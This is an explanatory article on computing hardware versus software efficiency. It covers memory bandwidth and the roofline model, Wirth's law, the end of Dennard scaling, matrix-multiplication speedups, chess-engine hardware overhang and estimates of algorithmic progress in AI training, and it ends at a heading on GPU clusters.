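# Whether hardware has outpaced software: computing power, memory, and the pace of AI progress

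## Processors, memory and what it means for one of them to be the limit

A computer does its work in processors and keeps its data in memory. Engineers have improved both enormously over the past half-century, though at different rates, and programmers have made uneven use of the gains. Computer engineers have long asked which part of a machine limits the programs that run on it, and how much of its power those programs leave unused. These questions now matter for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because forecasts of AI progress commonly start from a count of computing power. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025. A count of processors is misleading, though, when something other than the processor limits a program's speed.

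### Capacity, bandwidth and latency

A processor carries out instructions, which mostly do arithmetic, compare values or copy data. Engineers usually state its arithmetic speed in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A manufacturer's peak figure assumes that every arithmetic circuit works in every clock cycle. The figure also depends on how many bits each number uses. Epoch AI notes that, as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed, and the common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

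Memory holds the numbers and the instructions. A processor has a small amount of very fast memory, called caches, on the same chip. Most of the memory is on separate chips, usually DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Accelerators are chips, such as GPUs and Google's TPUs, that do the arithmetic of AI models in parallel. They usually have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is DRAM stacked in layers and placed right beside the accelerator.

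A memory's capacity is the number of bytes it holds. Its bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between it and the processor, and its latency is the delay between asking for data and receiving it. These vary independently, as the ballpark figures below show. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), by two engineers at Google, gives figures for these and other kinds of memory. The last column is simple division.

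| Memory | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Read latency (nanoseconds) | Time to read all of it once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stack of HBM4 | 48 | 1,638 | 10–100 | 0.03 seconds |
| One module of DDR5, ordinary DRAM | 64 | 51 | 10–100 | 1.3 seconds |
| One flash storage card | 4,096 | 4 | tens of thousands | 17 minutes |

The HBM stack holds less than the ordinary module but delivers about 32 times as many bytes per second, with much the same delay. Low latency does not guarantee high bandwidth. One read from HBM4 returns 32 bytes. If each read takes 100 nanoseconds and the processor issues them one after another, only 0.32 GB arrives per second, about a five-thousandth of what the stack can deliver. Reaching the full rate takes about 5,000 reads in progress at once. A program that runs through a long list can keep that many in progress because the addresses are known in advance.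 If each read supplies the address of the next, however, each must wait for the one before it, and more bandwidth would not make the program faster.

### The roofline model

Making a program run faster requires finding its binding constraint, which is the resource that would raise output if there were slightly more of it, when more of the others would not. *Roofline* (Williams, Waterman and Patterson, 2009) presents the standard tool for determining whether that constraint is arithmetic or memory bandwidth. It was written at Berkeley when chip makers were moving to processors with many cores.

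The reasoning takes a few lines. Suppose a program does *W* operations and moves *Q* bytes to and from memory, on a machine with peak speed *P* and bandwidth *B*. The arithmetic needs at least *W/P* seconds and the traffic at least *Q/B*. If the machine does both at the same time, the longer of the two sets the total. Dividing the work by that time gives the best speed the program can reach:

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

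Arithmetic intensity is *W/Q*, the number of operations per byte moved. A graph of attainable speed against intensity rises in a slanting line and then runs flat, like a roof. A program is memory-bound if its intensity falls under the slope and compute-bound if it falls under the flat part. The two parts meet at what Williams and colleagues call the ridge point, where intensity equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. This is the lowest intensity at which a program can reach the machine's peak speed.

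Two AMD processors in the paper illustrate the constraint. The Opteron X4 had slightly more than four times the peak speed of its predecessor, the X2, but fitted the same socket and so had the same peak memory bandwidth. This raised the ridge point from 1.0 to 4.4 operations per byte, and a program with an intensity below 1 gained nothing from the extra speed. Arithmetic speed has also grown faster than memory bandwidth across the industry. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimates that arithmetic speed has doubled about every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth about every 4.1.

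### Two programs on one accelerator

Nvidia's H100, an accelerator from 2022, has a published peak of about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ridge point of about 295 operations per byte. A 16-bit number occupies two bytes, so each number that arrives from memory must be used in about 590 operations to keep the arithmetic circuits busy.

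When a program adds two long lists entry by entry, the chip reads two numbers and writes one for each addition. That moves six bytes per operation, an intensity of one-sixth. Under the roofline formula, the program can run at no more than 0.56 trillion operations per second, less than a thousandth of the peak. (The 990 trillion peak applies only to circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. The general-purpose circuits that would do this job have a lower peak, but it is still far above 0.56 trillion.) Because memory bandwidth is the limit, doubling it would double the speed, while even ten times as much arithmetic hardware would make no difference.

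Multiplying two square matrices is different because each number is used many times. With *n* rows and *n* columns, each of the *n*² entries in the result takes *n* multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of roughly 2*n*³ operations. The program must move at least 6*n*² bytes to read both matrices and write the result once each. The intensity is therefore *n*/3, so it grows with the size of the matrix. At *n* = 256 it is about 85, and the H100 can reach at most 29 per cent of its peak. The program reaches the ridge at about *n* = 890. At *n* = 4,096 the intensity is over 1,300, and bandwidth no longer matters much.

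Those figures assume that the chip can hold the data it is working on in its own small memory and never has to fetch the same number twice. Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption in *AI and Memory Wall* and note that it gives an upper bound on the reuse a real program achieves. But multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers allows almost no reuse. Each entry of the matrix is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 1 however large the matrix is, and the H100 again runs at a third of one per cent of its peak.

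### One program on four machines

The same program can also have different limits on different machines. Williams and colleagues ran four numerical programs on four computers of the day, tuning each program for each machine. One was the fast Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies and is widely used in image processing and data compression.

| Machine | Peak speed (billion FLOP/s) | Ridge point (operations per byte) | Intensity of the transform | Speed reached (billion FLOP/s) | Nearest limit |
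|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon | 75 | 6.7 | 1.64 | 9.7 | memory |
| AMD Opteron X4 | 74 | 4.4 | 1.64 | 14.0 | memory |
| Sun UltraSPARC T2+ | 19 | 0.33 | 1.09 | 9.2 | arithmetic |
| IBM Cell | 29 | 0.65 | 1.09 | 15.7 | arithmetic |

The Xeon had nearly four times the peak speed of the Sun machine and ran the transform about 5 per cent faster. Even the intensity was not a fixed property of the program. It was higher on the Xeon and the Opteron because their caches could hold a whole plane of the data, which saved trips to main memory. (Williams and colleagues count only the bytes that pass between the caches and main memory, and call the ratio operational intensity for that reason; most later writers use the older name.)

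All four programs came from scientific computing, and none was large matrix multiplication. Their intensities were low, with a median of 0.60 across the sixteen pairings of program and machine. The results are good evidence that the limit depends on which program runs on which machine, but they are a poor guide to how often memory is the limit in general.

The roof is the maximum speed a program can reach, and many programs run well below it. On the Opteron X2, code with an uneven mix of additions and multiplications could reach only 8.8 of the 17.6 billion operations per second, and only 2.2 billion if it also failed to keep several operations going at once. Code that did not fetch data before it was needed got 11 of the available 15 GB per second of memory bandwidth, and 4.8 if its data was also in memory attached to the wrong processor. A slow program may therefore be limited by the hardware,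 or it may be written in a way that leaves most of the hardware unused. The roofline helps to tell these cases apart.

The formula leaves out other limits. One is memory capacity, since a program whose data do not fit needs a bigger memory or a second machine before its speed matters. A tutorial from Berkeley Lab lists network bandwidth, network latency and the time processors spend waiting for messages as other possible limits, any of which can be the main one in a large system. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking* therefore treats rooflines as a theoretical assessment and recommends also timing actual models on the hardware.

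### Language models as a workload

A language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token based on the ones so far. Most of the computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices. The entries of those matrices are the model's parameters, or weights, and there are billions of them or more. During training, which takes weeks or months, the developer's machines process a vast body of text and adjust the weights to improve the predictions. During inference, when the model is run, the weights stay fixed and the machine writes a reply one token at a time, adding each to the text before it computes the next.

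Memory capacity can be the first limit. Seventy billion weights at two bytes each take up 140 GB, and the common version of the H100 has 80 GB. Once the weights fit, perhaps across several chips, the arithmetic differs greatly between phases. Training and reading a prompt (prefill) handle many tokens together, which amounts to multiplying one matrix by another, while writing a reply (decode) is much closer to multiplying a matrix by a single list of numbers.

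Gholami and colleagues measured the consequence on an Intel server processor, serving one request at a time. They compared BERT-Base, which processes all the tokens of a text at once, with GPT-2, which generates them one by one. The two models have largely the same configuration and need a similar number of operations, but GPT-2 took significantly longer at every text length tested because it moved orders of magnitude more bytes. Both models are tiny by present standards, and the researchers warn that the result need not hold for long prompts or for many requests served together. The same mechanism applies to current systems, but this test doesn't show how large the gap is in them.

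The limit also depends on the model's design, so it can differ even on the same chip. Ma and Patterson list memory bandwidth and the latency of the links between chips as the main bottlenecks for writing text with an ordinary model. For models that keep many specialised blocks of weights and use a few at a time, they add memory capacity to the list. For diffusion models, which produce a whole output at once and then refine it, they list only arithmetic.

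Estimates of how much the world's computing capacity has grown depend on the workload. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li uses Epoch AI's data on chip sales to estimate capacity for running agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while peak 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index, described in Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), that includes memory and the links between chips as well as FLOP/s. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, the index is calculated for requests that each come with 262,000 tokens of stored text and add about 1,000 new ones. On that load, the index rates Nvidia's GB300 at eight times the older H200, a far wider gap than in peak arithmetic. When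 Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the calculated throughput. The 4.6-fold figure is an estimate for one demanding kind of use, and capacity for training may not have grown by the same multiple.

### Four separate claims

People who say that hardware has outpaced software, or that memory is holding computers back, may mean that software is wasteful, that machines sit idle, that memory is too slow or too small for the processor, or that the world makes too few memory chips. Any one of these claims can be true while the others are false.

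Software is wasteful if it does more operations, or moves more bytes, than the task requires. Programmers can test for this by rewriting the program, or replacing its method with a better one, and timing both versions on the same machine. Processor utilization isn't enough to identify waste, because a badly chosen method can keep every circuit busy with needless work.

Idleness can be measured as the time processors spend without a job or as the share of their peak speed that goes unused. Operators' logs can help measure the first if they record how many processors had a job and for how much of the day. For accelerators, the usual measure is model FLOP utilisation, the share of peak FLOP/s used for operations the model needs. A low value can result from poor scheduling or from the limits of memory speed. The list addition above would leave more than 99.9 per cent of the H100's peak arithmetic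 unused while its memory ran at full speed, and better scheduling would not change that.

The best evidence that memory is too slow or too small for its processor comes from changing one and keeping the other the same. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips nearly allow this test. They have the same peak arithmetic speed, but the H200 has more bandwidth and, according to Epoch AI, 76 per cent more memory. If a job runs no faster on the H200, neither bandwidth nor capacity was limiting it. Where such a comparison is impossible, the next best test is to compare the job's measured arithmetic intensity with the machine's ridge point, at least for bandwidth.

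A shortage of memory chips is a market condition, which shows up in prices, order books and accelerators that can't be finished for lack of HBM. Ma and Patterson report that prices of all memory and storage devices surged in 2026 on unexpected demand, and Epoch AI considers HBM "perhaps the most binding constraint" on AI chip production as of late 2025. Epoch AI puts the total HBM bandwidth shipped with AI chips at 68 to 75 million terabytes per second, growing 4.0 to 4.5 times a year, but shipments alone are weak evidence about a shortage because supply can grow that fast and still fall short of demand. A shortage also doesn't mean that the memory on each chip is slow, since an accelerator may have ample bandwidth for its work and still be nearly impossible to buy. It could make processors slower, though, if designers respond by fitting less memory to each one.

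## What software has done with faster hardware

"A Plea for Lean Software" (Wirth, 1995) is the best-known statement that software wastes the gains of hardware. Wirth, the Swiss computer scientist who designed the programming language Pascal, compared programs from about 1970 with those of 1995. An early text editor needed about 8 kilobytes of memory, and a compiler, which translates a programmer's text into instructions for the processor, fitted into 32 kilobytes. By 1995, editors needed about 100 times as much memory, and compilers needed megabytes. Wirth thought the newer programs did much the same jobs as the old ones and would have been unusable without hardware a thousand times as fast.

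The article contains the sentence that people now call Wirth's law: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." Wirth credited it to Martin Reiser, who made a similar remark in a 1991 book about Oberon, a computer system that Wirth helped write. Programmers have a similar joke, "What Andy giveth, Bill taketh away", which refers to Andy Grove, who ran Intel, and Bill Gates of Microsoft.

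Taken literally, Wirth's law means that the same task takes longer on each new computer. Wirth didn't defend it in that form, and he wrote that nobody could prove or refute such laws. His figures support a weaker claim. Intel's 80x86 processors became 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993. If people waited as long for an editor in 1993 as they had in 1978, software had absorbed the whole gain, but the wait had not grown.

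Wirth offered Oberon as evidence that programs could be much smaller. He and Jürg Gutknecht wrote it between 1986 and 1989, and it included a file system, a window manager, a network, a compiler and several editors. Its core, including the editor and compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. Oberon is the closest the article comes to an experiment, but it isn't a like-for-like comparison. The basic system used text alone, without icons or pictures, so some of the memory that other systems used went to features that Oberon left out. Wirth considered those features "nice to have", but many customers evidently valued them more highly.

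*Some software bloat is OK* (2025) makes a similar comparison, noting that the calculator in Windows 11 uses over 30 megabytes of memory, while all of Windows 95 could run in 4. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024) adds that bloat makes software less secure, since every borrowed component gives attackers more code to exploit. One of its examples is a security product from Barracuda, which relied on an outside library that would execute code hidden in the spreadsheets it scanned.

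### Why faster machines get heavier programs

Wirth mostly blamed time pressure. The first product on the market tends to beat a better one that arrives later, so programmers patch what they have instead of simplifying it. He also blamed vendors who accept nearly every feature users request and then ship them all to everyone.

*Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018), a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calls performance "the currency of computing". Programmers give up some of it to get other properties they want, such as reliability, clarity or the ability to run on many kinds of machine. Suppose a careful programmer can make a task run in 1 millisecond, while a simpler program takes 50 milliseconds but saves a week of work. Few users would notice the difference. As processors get cheaper and programmers don't, the simpler program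 is more often the better choice.

Programmers usually save labour by building on layers of existing software. They write in a language that checks for errors and reclaims unused memory automatically, and use a framework that someone else built on several libraries. Each layer saves work once but adds time to every run. Whether this is wasteful depends on how often the program runs. Saving a week of labour is worth adding a few milliseconds on one desktop, but it may not be when the same code runs constantly on a hundred thousand servers. Users also do most of the waiting, and they buy the new machines.

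Few good measurements show how much of this work is unnecessary. Altman (2011) reported that 28 per cent of the instructions in DaCapo, a standard collection of Java test programs, did nothing but copy data. Half of the copies came from routines that turn data into text or join pieces of text. Some copying is unavoidable, so removing unnecessary copies could save at most 28 per cent of instructions, which is significant but far less than a thousandfold reduction.

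Showing a typed letter on the screen is a task that has hardly changed since the 1970s. In *Computer latency: 1977–2017*, Dan Luu used a high-speed camera to measure the delay between pressing a key and seeing the letter. An Apple IIe from 1983 took about 30 milliseconds, while computers from the 2010s took between about 50 and 170, even though their processors had clocks more than a thousand times as fast. The literal version of Wirth's law holds here, but keyboards and displays account for part of the delay. The quickest of the newer machines had a screen that redrew itself 165 times a second, and the same machine was slower with an ordinary screen.

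### The end of automatic speed-ups

For a long time, programmers could make their programs run faster by waiting for a faster processor. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the speed of single processors grew by more than 50 per cent a year for 16 years. At that rate, a program that was three times too slow would be fast enough in under three years with no changes to its code. Leiserson explains in a lecture from the MIT course that programmers therefore had little reason to tune their programs until about 2004.

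The growth depended on a property of transistors that Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a chip, and its voltage, by a factor *k*, typically 1.4. Each logic gate then takes up 1/*k*² of the area, so *k*² times as many fit on the chip. The gates also switch *k* times as fast. The energy of one switch is proportional to the gate's capacitance, which falls by *k*, and to the square of the voltage, which falls by *k*². It therefore falls by *k*³ overall. Multiplying these gives the power that each square millimetre of chip uses:

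(number of gates) × (switches per second) × (energy per switch) = *k*² × *k* × 1/*k*³ = 1

Each generation had twice as many gates, running about 40 per cent faster, and the chip got no hotter per unit of area.

This stopped working when voltages could fall no further. According to slides from the National Research Council (2011), a transistor needs a threshold voltage of at least 200 to 300 millivolts to be a good switch, since below that it leaks too much current when it is off. The supply voltage has to be at least three times the threshold, so it cannot go below roughly 0.6 to 0.9 volts. With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only by *k*, and the product above becomes *k*² instead of 1. The heat from each square millimetre would then double with every generation if clock speeds kept rising as before. Chip designers had also been raising clock speeds faster than the gates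 themselves improved, which had used up much of the spare cooling capacity. Air cooling reaches its limit at about 130 watts per chip.

The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Manufacturers used the new ones to put several processors, or cores, on each chip, with each core running at a moderate speed. An old program gains little from this. If its instructions form a single sequence, it runs on one core and leaves the rest alone. Even a rewritten program gains only in the parts that can run side by side. If a share *p* of the work can be spread over *N* cores, the best possible speed-up is given by Amdahl's law:

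speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*N*)

A program with 90 per cent of its work spread over 18 cores runs 6.7 times as fast as on one core. Adding more cores could never make it more than 10 times as fast, because the remaining 10 per cent still takes as long as before. Compilers generally can't find the parallel parts on their own, so programmers had to reorganise their programs to get the gains that had once come with a new machine.

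### One multiplication in nine versions

Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, argue that most future gains in computer performance will have to come from software, algorithms and chip design instead of smaller transistors. Their main example is a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. A short version in Python took about seven hours. According to Mytton's *Paper notes*, translating it into C made it 47 times as fast, and further tuning made it 62,806 times as fast as the Python version, cutting the running time to 0.41 seconds.

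Schardl, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, presents a version with more steps in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023) and uses it for teaching at MIT. The timings below are from the fuller table in FastCode's course slides (2024), and each speed-up is one time divided by the next. The machine had 18 cores and a peak of 836 billion operations per second, according to Gu in *Algorithm Engineering*.

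| Version | Running time (seconds) | Speed-up over the version before | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | | 0.001% |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 | 0.007% |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 | 0.014% |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 | 0.09% |
| Compiler set to optimise | 54.6 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| Loops spread over the cores | 3.04 | 18 | 5.4% |
| Matrices divided into blocks | 1.30 | 2.3 | 13% |
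| Vector instructions, chosen by the compiler | 0.70 | 1.9 | 23% |
| Vector instructions, chosen by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 | 42% |

All nine versions do the same 137 billion additions and multiplications. They differ in how much work they do besides the arithmetic and in how well they use the machine.

Python is slow here because another program, the interpreter, reads each step and works out what to do while the calculation runs. A C compiler avoids this by translating the whole program into processor instructions beforehand. Together, the two changes of language make the calculation 18 times faster.

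Reordering the loops changes the order in which the program reads memory. The computer stores each matrix row by row, at eight bytes per number. In the original order, the innermost loop moves down a column, so each number it needs is 32 kilobytes from the previous one. Processors usually fetch memory in pieces of 64 bytes, so the program loads eight numbers and uses one. In the new order, the innermost loop moves along a row and uses all eight. Dividing the matrices into blocks also helps, because each block is small enough to stay in the caches while the processor works on it, which raises the arithmetic intensity. Together, the new loop order and the blocks make the program 15 times faster without changing the arithmetic.

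The rest of the speedup comes mainly from parallel hardware. Spreading the loops over 18 cores makes the program 18 times as fast, and vector instructions, which do the same operation on several numbers at once, add another factor of 3.3. Together they make the program about 59 times as fast. A program written as one sequence of single operations gets none of this gain.

The total speedup of 53,292 times overstates the waste in ordinary software. Matrix multiplication is unusually regular, with almost no steps that have to wait for others, and few people would write it in plain Python. PyPy's *Repeating a Matrix Multiplication Benchmark* (2018), an independent repeat of the test, found that a single call to the NumPy library was about 2,990 times as fast as the plain Python program, and warned that the example was bound to exaggerate. In the MIT test, Intel's library took 0.41 seconds, almost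 the same as the best hand-tuned version. For common tasks, somebody has often done the tuning already, and a programmer can use it with one line of code. The larger losses are probably in programs that spread their time over many unusual tasks, where a speedup of 50,000 times isn't available.

### Better methods

Programs can also get faster when someone finds a method that needs fewer steps. To find a name in an unsorted list of a thousand, a program may have to check every entry. If the list is in alphabetical order, the program can check the middle entry, discard half the list and repeat, which takes about 10 steps. With a million names, it takes about 20. Searching the unsorted list can therefore take about 100 times as many steps for a thousand names and 50,000 times as many for a million. Because a better algorithm's advantage can grow with the size of the problem, faster hardware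 can increase that advantage by letting people attempt larger problems.

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compiled performance records in logic problems, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from hardware, although the data were often noisy. This is evidence against the idea that software has only wasted faster hardware. However, researchers in these fields compete on speed or strength, while developers of everyday programs such as calculators were not competing to make them as lean as possible.

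A broader survey from 2021, Thompson and Sherry's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, found much less uniform progress. It used textbooks and over a thousand research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the known methods for one problem, and compared how the number of steps grows with the size of the input. Around half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved far faster than hardware, usually because a new method replaced one whose running time grew very quickly with the size of the problem. For inputs of a billion items, 43 per cent of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware, and the share was lower for smaller inputs. These are theoretical comparisons of worst-case step counts, and they don't show how often programmers adopt the better method. Mytton likewise questions how many published algorithms reach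 the applications that most programmers write.

Running old and new programs on both old and new machines avoids that problem. Fichte and colleagues did this in 2020 with programs that solve the kind of logic puzzles chip designers use to check circuits. According to Gwern's summary, performance had risen about 2.5-fold since 2000, and software had contributed slightly more than hardware, so new programs on old computers beat old programs on new ones.

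### A modern chess engine on a 1994 computer

Chess allows a more detailed comparison because players have ratings. In the Elo system, a player rated 200 above an opponent should score about three-quarters of the points in their games. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, who was rated around 2,850.

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how slow a computer could be and still reach that level with a modern program. He used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest traditional engines, which search possible moves and score the resulting positions. He ran 10,000 simulated matches against slowed-down copies of the same engine and against older engines, varying how many positions Stockfish could examine per game. He then used old benchmarks to work out which computer could examine that many positions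 in tournament time.

Stockfish had a rating of about 3,400 when running at full speed on a machine that performed about 100,000 million instructions per second. Its rating fell to Kasparov's level when it was slowed to 68 million instructions per second, about 1/1,500 of full speed. A desktop computer with Intel's 486 processor could perform 70 million in 1994, so with Stockfish, an ordinary office computer could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. Hippke estimates that the largest gap between the engines of the time and modern ones was slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power.

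The experiment has some limitations. Hippke estimates the error in his computing power figures at perhaps 20 per cent and certainly below 50, which hardly matters next to a factor of 100. He also kept memory constant, which may be unrealistic for very old machines. The follow-up *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* gives Stockfish's usual setting as 128 megabytes, which a 486-era computer could have had but rarely did. The follow-up also reports the reverse test, in which the 1990s engine Rebel 6 ran on a modern machine. Rebel lost all 1,000 matches, so new hardware wasn't enough to make the old program competitive, but the size of the gap can't be measured from a score of zero.

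Older hardware also limited which algorithms were useful. At speeds typical of the even older 386 processors, the gap between Stockfish and its predecessors shrank, since no method can do much with very few steps. Engines based on neural networks can beat traditional ones on modern machines, but they lose more strength on slower machines. Leela Chess Zero, one such engine, reached a rating of about 3,000 on a 200-megahertz Pentium, and Stockfish needed about half the computing power to match it. Some networks would not fit into an old computer's memory. Stockfish's developers also chose their improvements by playing huge numbers of test games on modern processors. A 486 could have run the finished program, but nobody in 1994 had the machines to develop it that way.

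Hippke took the result as a sign that other fields of AI might have a similar gap. If so, today's machines could run far more capable programs than anyone has written. Chess results alone aren't enough to establish this, and he suggested repeating the test for speech and image recognition.

### Algorithmic efficiency in AI

Researchers usually measure the algorithmic efficiency of a newer AI training method by how much less computation it needs to reach the same performance as an older one. A method that needs a tenth of the computation is ten times as efficient. In an early estimate of this kind, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019.

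Most later forecasts draw on a much larger estimate for language models. Ho and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models and concluded that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that efficiency doubled every eight months. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, implies a 32-fold increase in ten years. By these figures, software improved far faster than hardware, at least in language modeling.

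Such a statistical fit can't easily separate the effects of better methods and bigger machines, because developers adopted both at the same time. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this could cut the estimate by about a factor of ten. Later that year, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small language models, changed one component of the method at a time, and measured how much computation each version needed to reach the same prediction error.

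Most components made little difference. Better optimisers, which are the procedures for adjusting a model's weights, and better ways of keeping the numbers inside the network in a stable range each saved less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient as the baseline, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate results. Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for three things they had not tested: models that use only some of their weights for each token (a factor of 2), better training data (3) and better division of text into tokens (1.6). This brought the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

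### Gains that appear only at scale

Methods that help more in large training runs than in small ones could explain the missing gain. The main candidate is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. The experiment's baseline was an older design, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly.

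In both designs, more computation lowers the prediction error along a curve. There is a floor that no amount of training can remove, and the error above that floor falls as a power of the computation *C*, in proportion to *C* raised to −*s*. The exponent *s* measures how steeply the error falls. Suppose that the old design has the exponent *s*₁ and the new one *s*₂. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the computation that each needs gives the saving from the new design:

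gain = constant × *C* raised to the power (1 − *s*₁/*s*₂)

If the exponents are equal, the power is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new design's exponent is larger, the gain grows without limit as *C* increases, as it did for the alphabetical list.

Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017 had almost the same scaling exponent, so those improvements save about the same proportion of compute in small runs and large ones. Switching from LSTMs to transformers saved a larger proportion in larger runs. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a high level of error and 29 times as efficient at a lower one, and the curves imply a factor of about 77 at the training budgets of 2017.

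They identified one more gain that depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers with more computing power to spend most of it on larger models and little on more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, a rule named after their model Chinchilla. Following the older advice wastes a larger share of computing power as the budget grows. Extending the calculation to 2023 budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives a factor of 352 for the transformer under Kaplan's rule, 3.7 for the move to Chinchilla's rule and 2.6 for everything else. The product is about 3,360, still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000.

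The table compares these estimates. Each yearly rate is the total spread evenly over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, so the first is lower than the rate implied by an eight-month doubling time.

| Estimate of the gain in training efficiency, 2012–2023 | Total | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 22,000 | 2.5-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 2023 budgets | 3,360 | 2.1-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, with Whitfill's correction | about 2,200 | 2.0-fold |
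| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10¹⁶ operations | about 20 | 1.3-fold |

For a small training run, then, software may have improved more slowly than the 1.4-fold a year of Moore's law. All four figures also cover only the initial training on text. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, helped as much as increasing training computation by up to ten times, though each answer then takes much more computation. The measure counts only operations, so it doesn't capture methods that save time by moving fewer bytes.

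The estimate of 3,360 deserves less confidence than the small-scale results. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the fitted curves start at about 10¹⁶ operations, roughly a millionth of a 2023 compute budget. Extrapolating that far can turn a small error in an exponent into a large error in the estimate. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the exponents by a quarter in either direction. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might close part of the gap. The factor of 3.7 assumes that developers followed Kaplan's advice, which is unclear for many models. The experiments also left out training data, which could be a larger problem, since Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that progress in this stage of training now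 comes mostly from data.

If the scale effect is real, though, it changes what a yearly rate of software progress means. The computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year. A developer who keeps using the same transformer on ever larger budgets gets further ahead of a hypothetical LSTM, so measured efficiency rises every year even without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern models on growing budgets gains about 63 per cent a year in measured efficiency when compared with LSTMs, but only a one-off factor of two, with no growth after that, when compared with an ordinary transformer.

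On this evidence, software progress depends partly on growth in computing power, though forecasters often treat it as a separate, steady rate and multiply the two. If computing budgets stopped growing, much of the measured software progress would stop too. New inventions could still raise efficiency at a fixed budget, as the post-2017 improvements did to a modest extent. But finding the important ones may require large machines, because a method whose advantage grows with scale can look unremarkable, or even worse than the old one, in the small experiments most researchers can afford.

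## How much computing capacity goes unused

Computing power can go to waste at several stages. Some chips have no job because nobody wants them, they don't suit the jobs in the queue, or the building lacks the electricity to run them. Other chips are assigned to a job that isn't using them, as when a researcher reserves one for the day and spends the morning writing code. A chip may also be running a program that is waiting for data from memory, a disk or another chip. Even busy arithmetic circuits can do less useful work than the chip's peak speed implies, for instance if the program repeats calculations instead of storing the results.

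These losses multiply. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that jobs hold 80 per cent of a cluster's chips, that programs are active on those chips 70 per cent of the time, and that active chips do useful operations at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The share of peak capacity in use is then

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.224

or about 22 per cent. The last factor covers both waiting for data and needless work. The multiplication is valid only if each percentage is a share of what the stage before left over. Published figures rarely fit together in this way, because some researchers count jobs, others count hours and others count arithmetic operations. Multiplying figures from different studies can therefore count the same loss twice.

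### Why a GPU can read 100 per cent

The usual figure for "GPU utilisation" comes from nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard monitoring tool. It is essentially the share of time in which any program was running on the chip, however little of the chip that program used. Nvidia's A100 accelerator has 108 streaming multiprocessors, the blocks that contain its arithmetic circuits. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) points out that a job using only one of them can still produce a reading of 100 per cent while the other 107 are idle.

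They used a different Nvidia counter, which averages activity over all the multiprocessors. This is a better measure, but a multiprocessor can be active without doing anything useful. Their test program was an endless loop that produced nothing useful, and if it had run on all 108 multiprocessors, either counter would have read about 100 per cent. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) compares eight measures for the same reason. Arithmetic use is often low while a language model generates text, and a single percentage can't show which of several possible causes is responsible.

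### Servers and shared GPU clusters

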